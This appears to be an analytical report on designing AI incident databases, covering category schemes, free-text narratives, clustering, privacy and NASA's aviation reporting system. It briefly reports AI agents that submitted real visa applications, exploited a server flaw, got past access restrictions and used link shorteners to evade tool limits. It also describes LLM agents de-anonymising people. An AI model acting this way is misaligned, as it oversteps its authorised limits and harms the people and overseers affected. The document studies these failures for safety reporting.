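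Unlike other incidents, repeats of a known incident can enter the AI Incident Database as variants even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. This lets people submit first-hand accounts without waiting for press coverage. It also makes a new failure easier to miss, because someone outside the company can often only guess whether the causes match. If a second customer took a double dose on the pharmacy chatbot's advice, an editor would naturally file it with the first case, even though the second error might have come from a mistranslated label rather than a missing tablet strength.

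Harm to society may have no identifiable victim. The AIID's incident 348 concerns evidence that YouTube recommended content about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted that the election was legitimate. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, though the effect on political debate could matter a great deal. The Dutch scandal injured particular families and also led the government to resign. A field for the number of people harmed could include the families but not the political damage. The AIID includes such incidents, and its editors consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

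Finally, a report may lack facts that the reporter can't get or that nobody can. A newspaper may not have a company's logs, but a regulator could demand them. If the company never kept logs, or someone destroyed them, even a mandatory reporting law can't produce them. The editors also point out that causation depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Investigators might establish how the Dutch algorithm treated a family's file and still not know whether an official would have accused that family anyway. On the OECD's form, "contributed to the incident" would be the safe answer, but reporters could choose it for nearly any case involving both people and software.

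More space for text wouldn't recover these facts, but it would let a writer explain which ones are uncertain and why. The editors don't see the uncertainty as a reason to give up on reporting, since aviation and cybersecurity have built useful reporting systems despite the same problem.

### How a new failure disappears into the totals

Even if every reporter writes a good description, an analyst who watches only the category totals can miss a new failure. Suppose a database normally receives about 250 reports a year in each of three categories: security breaches, privacy violations and service failures. Then AI agents start leaving a practice environment and acting on live websites. The database receives 24 reports of this new problem, and because no category fits, reporters file eight under each of the three.

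Each total rises from about 250 to about 258. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of a yearly total (how much it normally varies by chance) is about the square root of 250, or 16, which is twice the increase. Adding the three categories together doesn't help much, because the combined total of 750 has a standard deviation of about 27, which is still more than the combined increase of 24.

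A careful analyst might investigate any category that rises at least two standard deviations above its average, here 282 reports or more. A category has about a 2% chance of reaching that level in an ordinary year, and about a 7% chance with the eight extra reports. The new failure would have to produce roughly 96 reports, four times as many, before each category had an even chance of triggering an investigation. In practice it would probably take more, because news coverage comes in bursts and makes the totals vary more than this calculation assumes.

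If the 24 reports had their own category, an analyst would almost certainly notice its rise from zero to 24. "Other" could work almost as well if it is small. If it normally receives 40 reports a year, its standard deviation is about 6, so 24 more would be an increase of nearly four standard deviations. If it normally receives 600, 24 more would be an increase of only about one standard deviation. The common instruction to choose the closest option is therefore bad advice for someone reporting a new kind of failure, as long as few people use "other".

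Anthropic's report illustrates how a list of harms could separate related failures. Besides the submission of sensitive forms, it describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. The server case might count as a security breach and the data case as an economic loss, while the link-shortening case might not count as a harm at all. In several of these cases a model got around an obstacle or a limit, but a list of harms would not group them by that shared behaviour.

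The same scattering makes cases hard to find later. A researcher in 2028 might want every early case of an agent leaving a practice environment. No category has that name, so the researcher would have to read all 774 reports in the three categories to find the 24 relevant ones. A text search would be faster but could miss cases, because one reporter may have written "sandbox", another "test site" and a third "simulation". Even an imperfect search is better than none, and the researcher could not run one if the database had kept only the fields and not the written descriptions.

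### When categories become outdated

A category list can fit well when its designers write it and badly a few years later. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They offer this as an illustration and haven't measured it, but it is plausible. If the list offered decision trees, older image-recognition networks and hand-written rules, nearly every chatbot incident would go under "other", and that category would be too large for 24 unusual reports to stand out.

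Adding "transformer" would solve that problem for a while, but the label would then apply to too many incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy includes transformers among its methods. Most current chatbots and agents use them, so the label is accurate for a large share of recent incidents but does little to distinguish one from another, and an analyst who wants to know why agents get past their limits learns almost nothing from it.

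Revising the list of categories makes it harder to compare years. Suppose a database has 1,000 reports in 2026, with 300 under "other" and 200 under "security breach". In 2027 it adds a category called "agent exceeded its limits", and reporters use it for 120 events that they would have put under "other" and 40 that they would have put under "security breach". A chart would show security breaches falling by a fifth, even if the mix of events was the same in both years.

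Recoding the 2026 reports would correct the chart only if the old narratives included the facts the new category depends on. Someone who reported a strange form submission in 2026 may not have mentioned that the agent was supposed to stay on a practice site, because no one had yet treated that detail as important. The recoded total for 2026 would then be too low, and the new failure would seem to have grown faster than it did.

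Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. Broad categories last longer. "The AI system did something it shouldn't have" would have worked in 2016 and will probably work in 2036, but it wouldn't help an engineer prevent anything. Types of harm should last longer as categories than types of technology, because a broken arm can be recorded the same way whatever software was involved. Technical causes matter more for prevention, but their categories are the most likely to need revision.

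Designers could try to anticipate new failures by borrowing categories from lists of possible future risks. Sidhu and colleagues regard the mismatch between such lists and records of actual incidents as another open problem. A risk list might include, for example, AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. The model that applied for visas seems to have been trying to finish its assigned task in a way nobody had approved. An editor could file the incident under that risk as a mild example, but a reader who saw only the category's total might imagine something much more alarming than 20 incomplete forms.

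### The case for fixed forms

Much of this loss limits what people can count rather than what the database stores. The OECD's mandatory description has room for both the practice page and the 19 applications in August. An analyst who works only from a spreadsheet of ticked boxes misses those facts. This is a good reason to give analysts the descriptions too, but it only weakly supports removing the boxes.

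The residual category can also be useful if someone has the job of reading it. At forty reports a year, one person could read them all, notice that several describe agents on live websites, and propose a new category before the failure became common. Reading several thousand a year would be a substantial job, so the method depends on keeping the other categories up to date so that fewer reports end up in "other". It also depends on a text box beside "other", because a tick alone doesn't show what happened.

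Not every unfamiliar event needs a new category. In many ways the visa case belongs with other cases in which an AI system caused an event without being told to. A database that gave each odd story its own label would soon have hundreds of labels with one or two incidents in each, and nobody could see a pattern in those either. While the evidence is thin, it is sensible to use an existing category, as long as the description has enough detail for the incident to be reclassified later.

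People who write narratives leave things out too, sometimes deliberately. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved in its cases and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Other omissions probably depend on what the writer found interesting. In his summary of the visa case, Hoefer explains that the practice form failed to load but doesn't mention that 19 of the 20 applications came in August. The article in EconoTimes gives the number for each month but never mentions the practice form, so a reader would learn when the applications happened but not why.

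EconoTimes doesn't name the model that applied for the visas. The omission is easy to miss in a fluent article, but a form with a field for the system's name and version would show it as a blank, and an editor could ask Anthropic to fill it in.

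## Finding new kinds of failure in narrative reports

A written description can correct a wrongly ticked box, and it can record a problem the form has no box for. The best evidence for both comes from medicine, where researchers have compared the fields and the free text of the same records. There is less evidence that narratives reveal failures nobody had thought of. Most of what these researchers found in the text was familiar to doctors but missing from the form.

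### What free text adds to medical records

The German Stroke Registry follows patients whose doctors removed a clot from a blocked brain artery. Staff tick boxes for common complications and describe others in free text. *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,069 patients from 30 centres and used a language model to code 9,146 text entries. It counted 16,359 complications other than death, including repeats recorded at later stages of care. Of these, 54.3% appeared only in the text, 41.2% only in the tick boxes and 4.5% in both.

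The 54.3% mostly reflects gaps in the form. Of the 8,891 complications found only in the text, 7,546 were of kinds the form had no box for, most often pneumonia, urinary tract infection and delirium. Pneumonia is a well-known complication of stroke, and a box for it would probably have captured many of these cases. For the eight kinds that did have a comparable box, the text added 1,345 cases to the 6,867 in the fields, an increase of 19.6%.

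The free text would also have been a poor replacement for the checkboxes. Staff mentioned only about 11% of those 6,867 cases in the text and recorded 94.3% of recurrent strokes only in the checkboxes, apparently because they saw little reason to write out what they had already ticked.

The extra detail also did little to help predict how patients fared. Asperger and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They started with a model that had only a count of the ticked complications. Adding the specific complications from both sources improved its prediction of a good recovery by 0.025. When the model also had the severity of the stroke's effects at discharge, the gain was 0.002. But prediction is a narrow test of a narrative's value. A hospital that wants to prevent pneumonia needs to know which patients caught it, even if the discharge score already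 shows that they did badly.

A report's narrative can also contradict the harm category that staff selected. Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, examined reports from England and Wales about injectable drugs for dying patients outside hospital. They screened a random 1,000 of the 20,958 reports that staff had marked "no harm", and 388 met their criteria. In 107 of those (28%), the narrative described harm. In one case a nurse gave ten times the prescribed dose of an antipsychotic, and the researchers judged that the error had probably hastened the patient's death.

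The researchers counted psychological harm, which the official definition of harm did not explicitly include at the time. This explains part of the gap, but only 11 of the 107 reports described psychological harm alone. Without them, a quarter of the "no harm" reports would still describe physical harm. The study looked only at reports marked "no harm", so it can't show how often staff record harm when there was none.

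Reporters have filed many deaths under other categories in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) database of medical device reports, even though deaths should be harder to misclassify than distress. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device* (2021) searched nearly three decades of reports for phrases such as "patient died" and checked samples by hand. It estimated that reporters had filed 17% of the reports involving a death under injury, malfunction or another category. Some of those choices may have been correct, because a report can mention a death without belonging in the death category, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. According to the study, death is the only category in which the agency routinely reviews every report, but the FDA says that it reviews every report in the database.

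Someone who only counts the checked boxes can also make the opposite error with AI devices, blaming a device for harm it may not have caused. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports in the same database about devices with AI functions. Reporters had filed only two as deaths, both involving a blood glucose monitor, and nothing in either narrative suggested that the device was to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease and the reporter filed an injury, but the company investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software.

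The narratives could not supply all the missing information. The event's location was missing from all 943 reports and its date from 32%, and some manufacturers wrote that users had not answered their questions. Babic and colleagues also describe failures that no single report can show, however well written. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have the disease. The device is badly calibrated, but each wrong prediction looks like bad luck to the doctor who sees it.

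### Evidence from verbal autopsies

In places where many people die without seeing a doctor, interviewers ask relatives a fixed list of questions and also let them describe the death in their own words. This interview, called a *verbal autopsy*, lets researchers compare the answers with the description.

Wen, Assalif and colleagues (2025), in *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, compared ways of assigning causes to 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. GPT-5, given the narrative and the person's age and sex, scored 0.71 for chance-corrected agreement with doctors. Two older programs that used the questionnaire each scored 0.44. The comparison favours the narrative because the doctors had read it too. The sample also included only deaths on which two doctors had initially agreed. GPT-5 differs from the older programs in much more than its input, so the gap can't all be attributed to the narrative.

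*Exploring the role narrative free-text plays in discrepancies* (Rankin, Lorenz and colleagues, 2012) describes a fairer test in Burkina Faso, in which the same program received the questionnaire first without details from the narrative and then with them. In a representative sample of 493 deaths, the narrative added on average only a third to a half of an indicator, such as a symptom, per death. The share of deaths that the program attributed to malaria did not change.

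The text mattered more in disputed cases. Rankin and colleagues found that, among 332 deaths for which the program but not the doctors had suggested malaria, adding the narratives cut malaria's share by 9.9 percentage points. An average over all reports can therefore hide most of a narrative's value, which may lie in the few cases that the fields describe badly. The program could also use a detail only if it matched one of 106 indicators already on its list, which limited what the text could contribute.

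Direct comparisons like these seem uncommon. *The Potential of Research Drawing on Clinical Free Text to Bring Benefits*, a review of British studies, found that few had measured what the free text added. Five studies of family doctors' records reported that free text improved the detection of symptoms or cases, or supplied more clinical information.

### Five ways to look for a new category

Researchers could search for deaths and pneumonia because both already had names. To find a failure that has no name yet, researchers have to group reports without relying on the form's categories.

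| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence that a new group is real | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Full reports | Categories with definitions and examples | Two readers notice the same pattern independently | Too slow for large collections; readers favour causes they know |
| Keyword search | Reports and a list of terms | Reports that contain the terms | A person reads the matches and confirms them | Misses unfamiliar wording; matches phrases such as "nobody died" |
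| Topic model | Word counts for each report | Sets of words that tend to occur together | The same set appears when the analyst changes the settings | Groups reports by subject instead of by failure |
| Clustering of embeddings | A list of numbers representing each report's meaning | Groups of similar reports | The group is dense, stable and easy to describe | Treats rare reports as noise or puts them in a familiar group |
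| Language-model summary | Reports and instructions | Proposed categories with descriptions | Separate runs propose it and people find it in the reports | Drops rare cases or invents a tidy pattern |

**Expert reading** remains the standard for judging the other methods. For *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers read 150 reports about systems with several interacting AI components, such as a search tool that feeds a chatbot. Each recorded where the failure began, how it spread and how it was detected, without choosing from a fixed list of answers. They then merged their notes into a list of 23 kinds of failure. One, an out-of-date search index, accounted for 10.7% of the incidents. The researchers accepted only incidents with a documented root cause, which probably excluded the failures that engineers understood least.

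Reading narrative reports can also show that an existing list of categories is inadequate. *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development* reviewed 1,486 patient safety incidents and found that categories had to be added for problems caused by technology. The work took both clinicians and computing specialists, because a nurse may recognise a dangerous delay without knowing that two programs failed to exchange data, and a programmer who knows about the failure may not realise that it endangers patients.

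**Keyword search** works best for failures that someone can already describe. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of a heart device, used search terms for eleven complications taken from published research. It also sorted device malfunctions into subtypes and put those that matched no pattern under "Other/Unspecified", so a new malfunction would go into a catch-all category, as it would on a form with fixed boxes. Keyword search also produces many false alarms. In the study of device deaths, some reports contained a suspicious phrase but were filed outside the death category. Only 23% of these described a death.

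**Topic models** don't need a list of terms. The best-known type, latent Dirichlet allocation, ignores word order and finds groups of words that often appear in the same reports. From a collection of pharmacy complaints, it might produce a topic such as "dose, tablet, chatbot, refill", which an analyst must name. The topic could include both a report of a chatbot that doubled a customer's dose and a report of one that correctly refused to give advice, because the two reports share most of their words. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between finding recurring failures and finding abstract topics in text.

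**Clustering** usually starts with a model turning each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. Decide what to embed. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the errors that language models make in tests, embeds information about the error along with the question. Otherwise two questions about chemistry might land together even though the model failed at arithmetic in one and misread a name in the other.
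2. Group the lists of numbers. One common method, k-means, needs to know the number of groups in advance and assigns every text to one of them. Another, HDBSCAN, looks for places where many texts lie close together and marks isolated texts as noise.
3. Check the separation. The *silhouette score* compares a text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.
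4. Describe each group. A person or a language model reads some examples and writes a definition. Examples from the edge of the group are useful here, because they show where it stops.

Clustering settings affect which failures are grouped together. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) used clustering to merge similar failure labels from an AI competition. It warns that the groups depended on the embedding model and on the distance at which two labels counted as similar. It clustered only the titles, which can leave out context in the descriptions.

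Analysts who want early warning of new kinds of failure should read the reports that HDBSCAN labels as noise. The first report of a new kind has no similar reports near it, so noise is the correct label. If the minimum group size is ten, the first nine reports of AI agents leaving a practice website could all be labelled noise. K-means would put the same reports in the closest familiar group, perhaps "website errors", and nobody would see that they were unusual.

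That is practical only if there isn't much of it. Asperger and colleagues tried six embedding models on the stroke registry, and HDBSCAN marked 62–71% of the entries as noise. With k-means, every model's silhouette score was below 0.30, and the researchers wanted at least 0.50. The entries were short and full of abbreviations, and one entry often described several complications, so a single embedding represented them badly.

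Language models did better on the same entries. Asperger and colleagues ran a model six times to propose broad areas, then had it propose categories within each area and combine those that overlapped. A smaller model labelled every entry, and the larger one reviewed those left under "other" and split the biggest categories. A neurologist checked each step. The final list had 89 categories. On 300 entries not used to develop the method, GPT-5.4's labels had an F1 score of 96.5% against the consensus of two clinicians. The clinicians could see the model's labels when they settled their disagreements, so the true figure may be lower.

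Repeating the runs helps remove categories that a model invented, but it can also remove a real, rare category that appeared in only one run. A team looking for new failures should keep the rejected categories and check them against the original reports.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

The Good–Turing estimator, from 1953, is the classic method for estimating the chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of reports. If 500 reports about chatbots include 20 kinds of failure that appear only once, that chance is about 20/500, or 4%. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

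*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for developers who must decide when to stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary estimate after every test may stop during a lucky streak. The paper's method instead calculates an upper limit that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of holding across all checks. On real records of coding agents' work, the method gave tighter limits than a simple Good–Turing method adjusted for repeated checks.

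The estimate depends on what counts as new. Li and colleagues suggest three rules. A failure could be new if it falls into a category with no earlier cases, if its description differs enough from every earlier one, or if the existing fixes would not address it. The rule based on fixes seems the most useful for safety work. Under that rule, a double dose caused by a mistranslated label would be new even if the database already held one caused by a missing tablet strength.

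The calculation would be less reliable for an incident database than for a test. Li and colleagues assume that developers draw test tasks at random, and they can correct for a known difference between those tasks and real use. But incident reports arrive in bursts when the press is interested, and the release of a new model can suddenly change which failures occur. Coders who divide failures into finer categories will also find more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate even if the reports are the same.

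### What researchers have tried on AI incident texts

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) applied embeddings to the AIID. Their program ranks existing incidents by how closely their text matches a new report, so that an editor can attach the report to the right incident. The data contained 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, and they set aside 475 reports for the final test.

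The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard method based on shared words. The model's score fell to 77.2% when it used titles alone, so the descriptions contributed a lot. Their length hardly mattered, since the score was 98.9% for descriptions shorter than the median and 97.3% for the others.

The program did well at recognising known incidents, which is useful, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the data. Given a report on an entirely new event, it would still rank the old incidents and offer the closest. Editors could treat a low similarity score as a sign that an event is new, but they would need to test where to set the limit. The AIID's incident descriptions may also have made the test easier, because editors write them from the reports, possibly including some of the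 test reports.

Even a perfect detector of new incidents would not identify which ones involve new kinds of failure. The hundredth voice-cloning scam, for example, is a new incident that uses a known method. A later report on a known crash can also reveal a new kind of failure, if it describes a cause that nobody had considered. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reports by their wording can miss causal mechanisms that the text doesn't describe.

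*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) comes closer to looking for new categories. It built scenarios from real cases of psychological harm involving AI, such as addiction and psychosis, and clustered them to look for themes beyond its initial harm categories. It also clustered the harmful responses that models gave in simulated conversations. These response clusters show how models can fail, but because the conversations were simulated, they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens to real users.

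The AIID's archive would allow a more direct test. Researchers could feed its reports to a program in date order and record when it first flagged a failure that is now familiar, such as invented legal citations. They could then compare that date with when editors or journalists first described the pattern. They would also have to count false alarms, since a program that flagged every tenth report would flag almost every new kind of failure early.

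### The weaknesses of narratives

People who write narrative reports often leave out details they aren't asked for. In the study of end-of-life care, many narratives were too short to show why staff had chosen "no harm", and the reports that researchers reclassified as harmful tended to be longer. Some of the reports that stayed under "no harm" may have said too little about the patient for the researchers to identify harm.

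For the same reason, if a narrative leaves out a detail, that is not evidence against it. Rankin and colleagues therefore kept a relative's "yes" to a question about a symptom even if the narrative never mentioned the symptom. Anyone counting AI incidents from narratives needs the same caution. If 30 of 100 reports mention that a person checked the system's output, the other 70 could include both cases where nobody checked and cases where the reporter didn't think the check worth mentioning.

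Reports also vary in vocabulary. The stroke registry's entries mixed languages, abbreviations and different terms for the same thing. When Asperger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 clearer rules and a dictionary of abbreviations, it found 92.9% of the correct labels, up from 83.3%. Such a dictionary would be harder to write for a general AI database, because the people who report to it range from engineers to frightened customers.

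There can also be more reports than staff have time to read. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly 60 people. Hospitals have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) write that many reports of medication errors go unanalysed and that hazards go undetected as a result.

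Reports drafted by language models could also make new failures harder to find. If hundreds of pharmacists ask the same assistant to edit their notes, the reports may share its phrasing and its usual way of ordering events. Clustering could then group them by the assistant's style. The assistant might also replace an odd detail with a more typical one, and the odd detail may be the only sign of a new failure. Keeping the reporter's original notes with the edited version would guard against both problems.

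Checkboxes do not reliably capture what narratives omit. *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform* explains that hospital staff rarely tick the boxes for contributing factors because the lists seldom reflect how several factors combine. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* gives the example of an ordering program that produces duplicate prescriptions. Staff can file this as a medication problem or a technology problem, but neither label shows how the software and the ward's routines interacted.

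Questions beside the text box might prompt people to write more, but the evidence that this would help is indirect. In *LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 identified causes of death from questionnaires and relatives' narratives. It was right for 49.4% of deaths with narratives under 250 characters and 63.2% of those with narratives over 1,000. Getting people to write more could therefore be worthwhile, although relatives may also have more to say about deaths that are easier to diagnose.

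Reporters who write more may also fill in the fields less completely. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* found that, in German reports of suspected drug reactions, the structured information was more complete when the reporter had written no narrative. Few reports lacked a narrative, and the reporters who left it out may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that a text box makes people neglect the fields.

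Hope and colleagues suggest that AI systems could tell reporters what else is needed to judge how serious an incident was. For an AI incident, a short set of questions might cover what the system did, what the reporter expected, what happened just before and how someone noticed the problem. In an experiment, researchers could give some reporters these questions and others a blank text box, then compare both sets of reports with the system's logs. They should also count the unexpected details in each set, because people who answer the four questions carefully may stop there and leave out something the questions didn't cover.

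## Privacy and confidentiality in fields and in narratives

Questions that prompt people to write more can also lead them to reveal private details. A customer explaining how the pharmacy chatbot doubled her dose might mention her heart condition, her town and the relative who found her. An incident report can expose four different things, and each needs its own protection.

| What the report exposes | A field that could do it | A sentence that could do it | Usual protection |
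|---|---|---|---|
| The person harmed | Town, date and age | "My daughter found me on the kitchen floor" | Broader fields, careful editing |
| The reporter | Employer and job title | "I was the only pharmacist on duty that night" | Storing the name separately, then deleting it |
| The company's secrets or liability | Product version | "We had known about this since March" | Confidentiality claims, legal protection |
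| A weakness that an attacker could use | Type of weakness | The exact phrase that makes the chatbot drop its dosage limits | Holding the phrase back until the company has fixed the fault |

A confidentiality rule can protect one party and leave another exposed. The infrastructure schema by Agarwal and Nene shields the reporter by hiding the submitter's details and sources, but the exact date, location and affected parties stay public and could identify the customer. Hiding the news source also achieves little, because a separate public field links to an article or other description of the incident.

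### What fixed fields protect

A fixed form protects people mainly by leaving out questions about personal details. Its answers are also easy to make less specific. Software can consistently change "14 March" to "first quarter" in 5,000 records at once, but narratives are harder to edit this way.

But a few answers that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. A field that names nobody but can help identify someone in this way is a *quasi-identifier*. Date of birth, sex and postcode are the standard example. Together they are probably enough to single out about 87% of people in the United States, an estimate that *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification by AI agents, cites as background.

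The usual measure of protection is *k-anonymity*. A set of records is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, someone who knows the country, month and industry of an incident can narrow the search to no fewer than five reports.

Suppose a database publishes those three fields for 5,000 reports from 40 countries, 12 months and 20 industries. There are 40 × 12 × 20 = 9,600 possible combinations, or cells, which is more than the number of reports. If the reports spread evenly, so that each is equally likely to land in any cell, the chance that none of the other 4,999 shares a given report's cell is

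(1 − 1/9,600)^4,999 ≈ 0.59

About 59% of the reports, or nearly 3,000, are therefore alone in their cell. Only about 0.2% are in a cell with at least five reports.

Publishing the quarter instead of the month, and one of six world regions instead of the country, changes this a great deal.

| Published fields | Cells | Share of reports alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|
| Country, month, industry | 9,600 | 59% |
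| Country, quarter, industry | 3,200 | 21% |
| Region, month, industry | 1,440 | 3% |
| Region, quarter, industry | 480 | 0.003%, or less than one report |

Even the last version isn't fully 5-anonymous, since about 40 reports would still be in cells with fewer than five reports. The operator could withhold those or merge their industries. With these changes, an analyst can no longer see a problem that affected one country in one month.

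The protection also disappears quickly as fields are added. If the database with regions and quarters also published which of eight types of harm each report involved, the number of cells would rise to 3,840 and 27% of the reports would again be alone in their cells. The OECD's framework has 29 fields, and an operator who checks each one separately could easily conclude that they are all harmless, even though a combination of them could single out a report.

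Real reports aren't spread evenly, which lowers the risk for some reporters and raises it for others. Suppose half of the 5,000 reports come from the United States, roughly its share of the AIAAIC Repository. If the database published country, month and industry, almost no American report would be the only one with its combination, but about 77% of reports from the other 39 countries would be. The overall share of such reports would fall from 59% to 38%, so the database would look safer even though a reporter in a small country faced a higher risk than with an even spread.

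A report that is alone in its cell identifies someone only to a reader who knows from another source, such as a local newspaper or a conversation at work, that a particular person had an incident in that month and industry. Reports that share a cell can still reveal private information. If all five reports in a cell describe self-harm, a neighbour who knows that a woman filed one of them learns about the self-harm without knowing which report is hers.

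### Narratives and chat logs

The operator can at least list the quasi-identifiers in a form, but can't know in advance how many a narrative will contain or what they will be. For example, "My daughter found me on the kitchen floor the morning after the flood" reveals a family relationship, a place and, to anyone who follows local news, a date.

According to *AgentDoxx*, the standard way to clean text for large public datasets is to run software that recognises and removes explicit identifiers such as names. The software leaves in other details, such as the flood and the daughter, that could help identify the writer. It used to be reasonable to hope that nobody would spend hours working out who the writer was, but language models have made this much easier.

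Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent internet access and text from people who had not used their real names. It identified users of the technology forum Hacker News, and participants in interviews that Anthropic had conducted and published, with few false matches. They also built a method for matching two collections of anonymous text:

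1. A language model extracts details that bear on identity from each person's writing.
2. A search using embeddings finds the people in the other collection whose details are most similar.
3. A model compares the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit.

In one test, researchers split a Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, then tried to match the two as if they came from different users. The same approach could in principle connect a pharmacist's unsigned incident report to her posts on a forum for pharmacists.

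*AgentDoxx* reports that its method identified 9 of the 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 44%. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because they publish papers about the work they describe in interviews. A customer who writes three sentences about her tablets is harder to identify, but an engineer who describes an unusual system failure and has given a conference talk about that system may be about as easy to identify as a scientist. A second study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), also re-identified participants from these interviews, so the result doesn't depend on one team's method.

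A model may also identify people without being asked to. *AgentDoxx* describes work by Ko and colleagues in which models inferred identities during ordinary analytical tasks. An operator who uses a language model to code narratives should therefore check its summaries and explanations for names that were not in the original reports.

There is much less evidence on defences. According to *AgentDoxx*, until recently no study had systematically measured how well countermeasures work against these agents or how much web search helps an attacker. A sensible precaution would be to have an agent try to identify the subject of each narrative before publication, and then edit the details it relied on. If the agent fails, that is only weak evidence that the subject will stay anonymous, because later agents may be better and the text will still be online.

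Editing also risks removing the details that explain the incident. Suppose the customer writes, "I'm on the half-strength tablets because of my kidneys." The kidney disease could help identify her, while the tablet strength explains why the chatbot's advice was wrong. An editor can cut the first and keep the second only if they understand the failure. Software that removes all medical details would protect the customer but make the report useless to engineers.

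Chat logs make both problems worse. A log is the best record of what the chatbot told the customer, and a summary from memory can't replace it. But she may have used the same conversation to ask about her divorce or her son's drinking, and her son never agreed to have his information reported. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep enough user data to investigate incidents while protecting privacy. They also warn that replacing names with codes or combining records doesn't reliably keep people from recovering sensitive information. A reporting system could ask for only the exchanges about the dose and require the company to preserve the rest in case an investigator needs it.

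### How NASA publishes pilots' narratives

A database can publish narratives and still protect privacy. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has long collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, and published many of their narratives.

The system grew out of a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

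The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, paid for a reporting system but asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. The system began operating in April 1976.

On the ASRS reporting form, reporters write their name and address in a top section called the ID strip and describe the event below it, which keeps identity and content physically separate. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the form is handled after submission.

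1. Staff stamp the report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days, assign broad categories and decide how much further work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
3. Analysts combine several reports of the same event into one record. They select some reports for full analysis and code them using the system's taxonomy.
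4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something, and adds the answer to the record.
5. Staff remove all identifying data. They return the ID strip to the reporter as proof of submission and delete any electronic copy of it.
6. After a final check of the coding, the record goes into the public database. NASA destroys the original report.

The timing of the fourth step matters because analysts can ask questions only until NASA returns the strip and no longer has the telephone number. Before then, an analyst can ask why the crew misread a chart and fill the kind of gap that weakens many narratives.

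The strip matters to the reporter because of a limited form of immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years
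- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still record that a violation occurred. The waiver removes the penalty for people who made a mistake and reported it promptly, but not for those who deliberately ignored a rule.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 per working day. By April 2026, the total had passed 2.3 million and the monthly figure was generally above 10,000, although it was 8,846 in February. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts. One from 2023 concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake closed pavement for an active area.

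These numbers are good evidence that people will write candidly for a public database under the right conditions, but weaker evidence for the effect of de-identification alone, because pilots also file to get the waiver. A database that copied NASA's editing but offered no waiver might receive far fewer reports. The numbers also don't measure how many reporters a determined person could identify. NASA designed its process long before an AI agent could compare a narrative about a diverted flight with flight records and local news.

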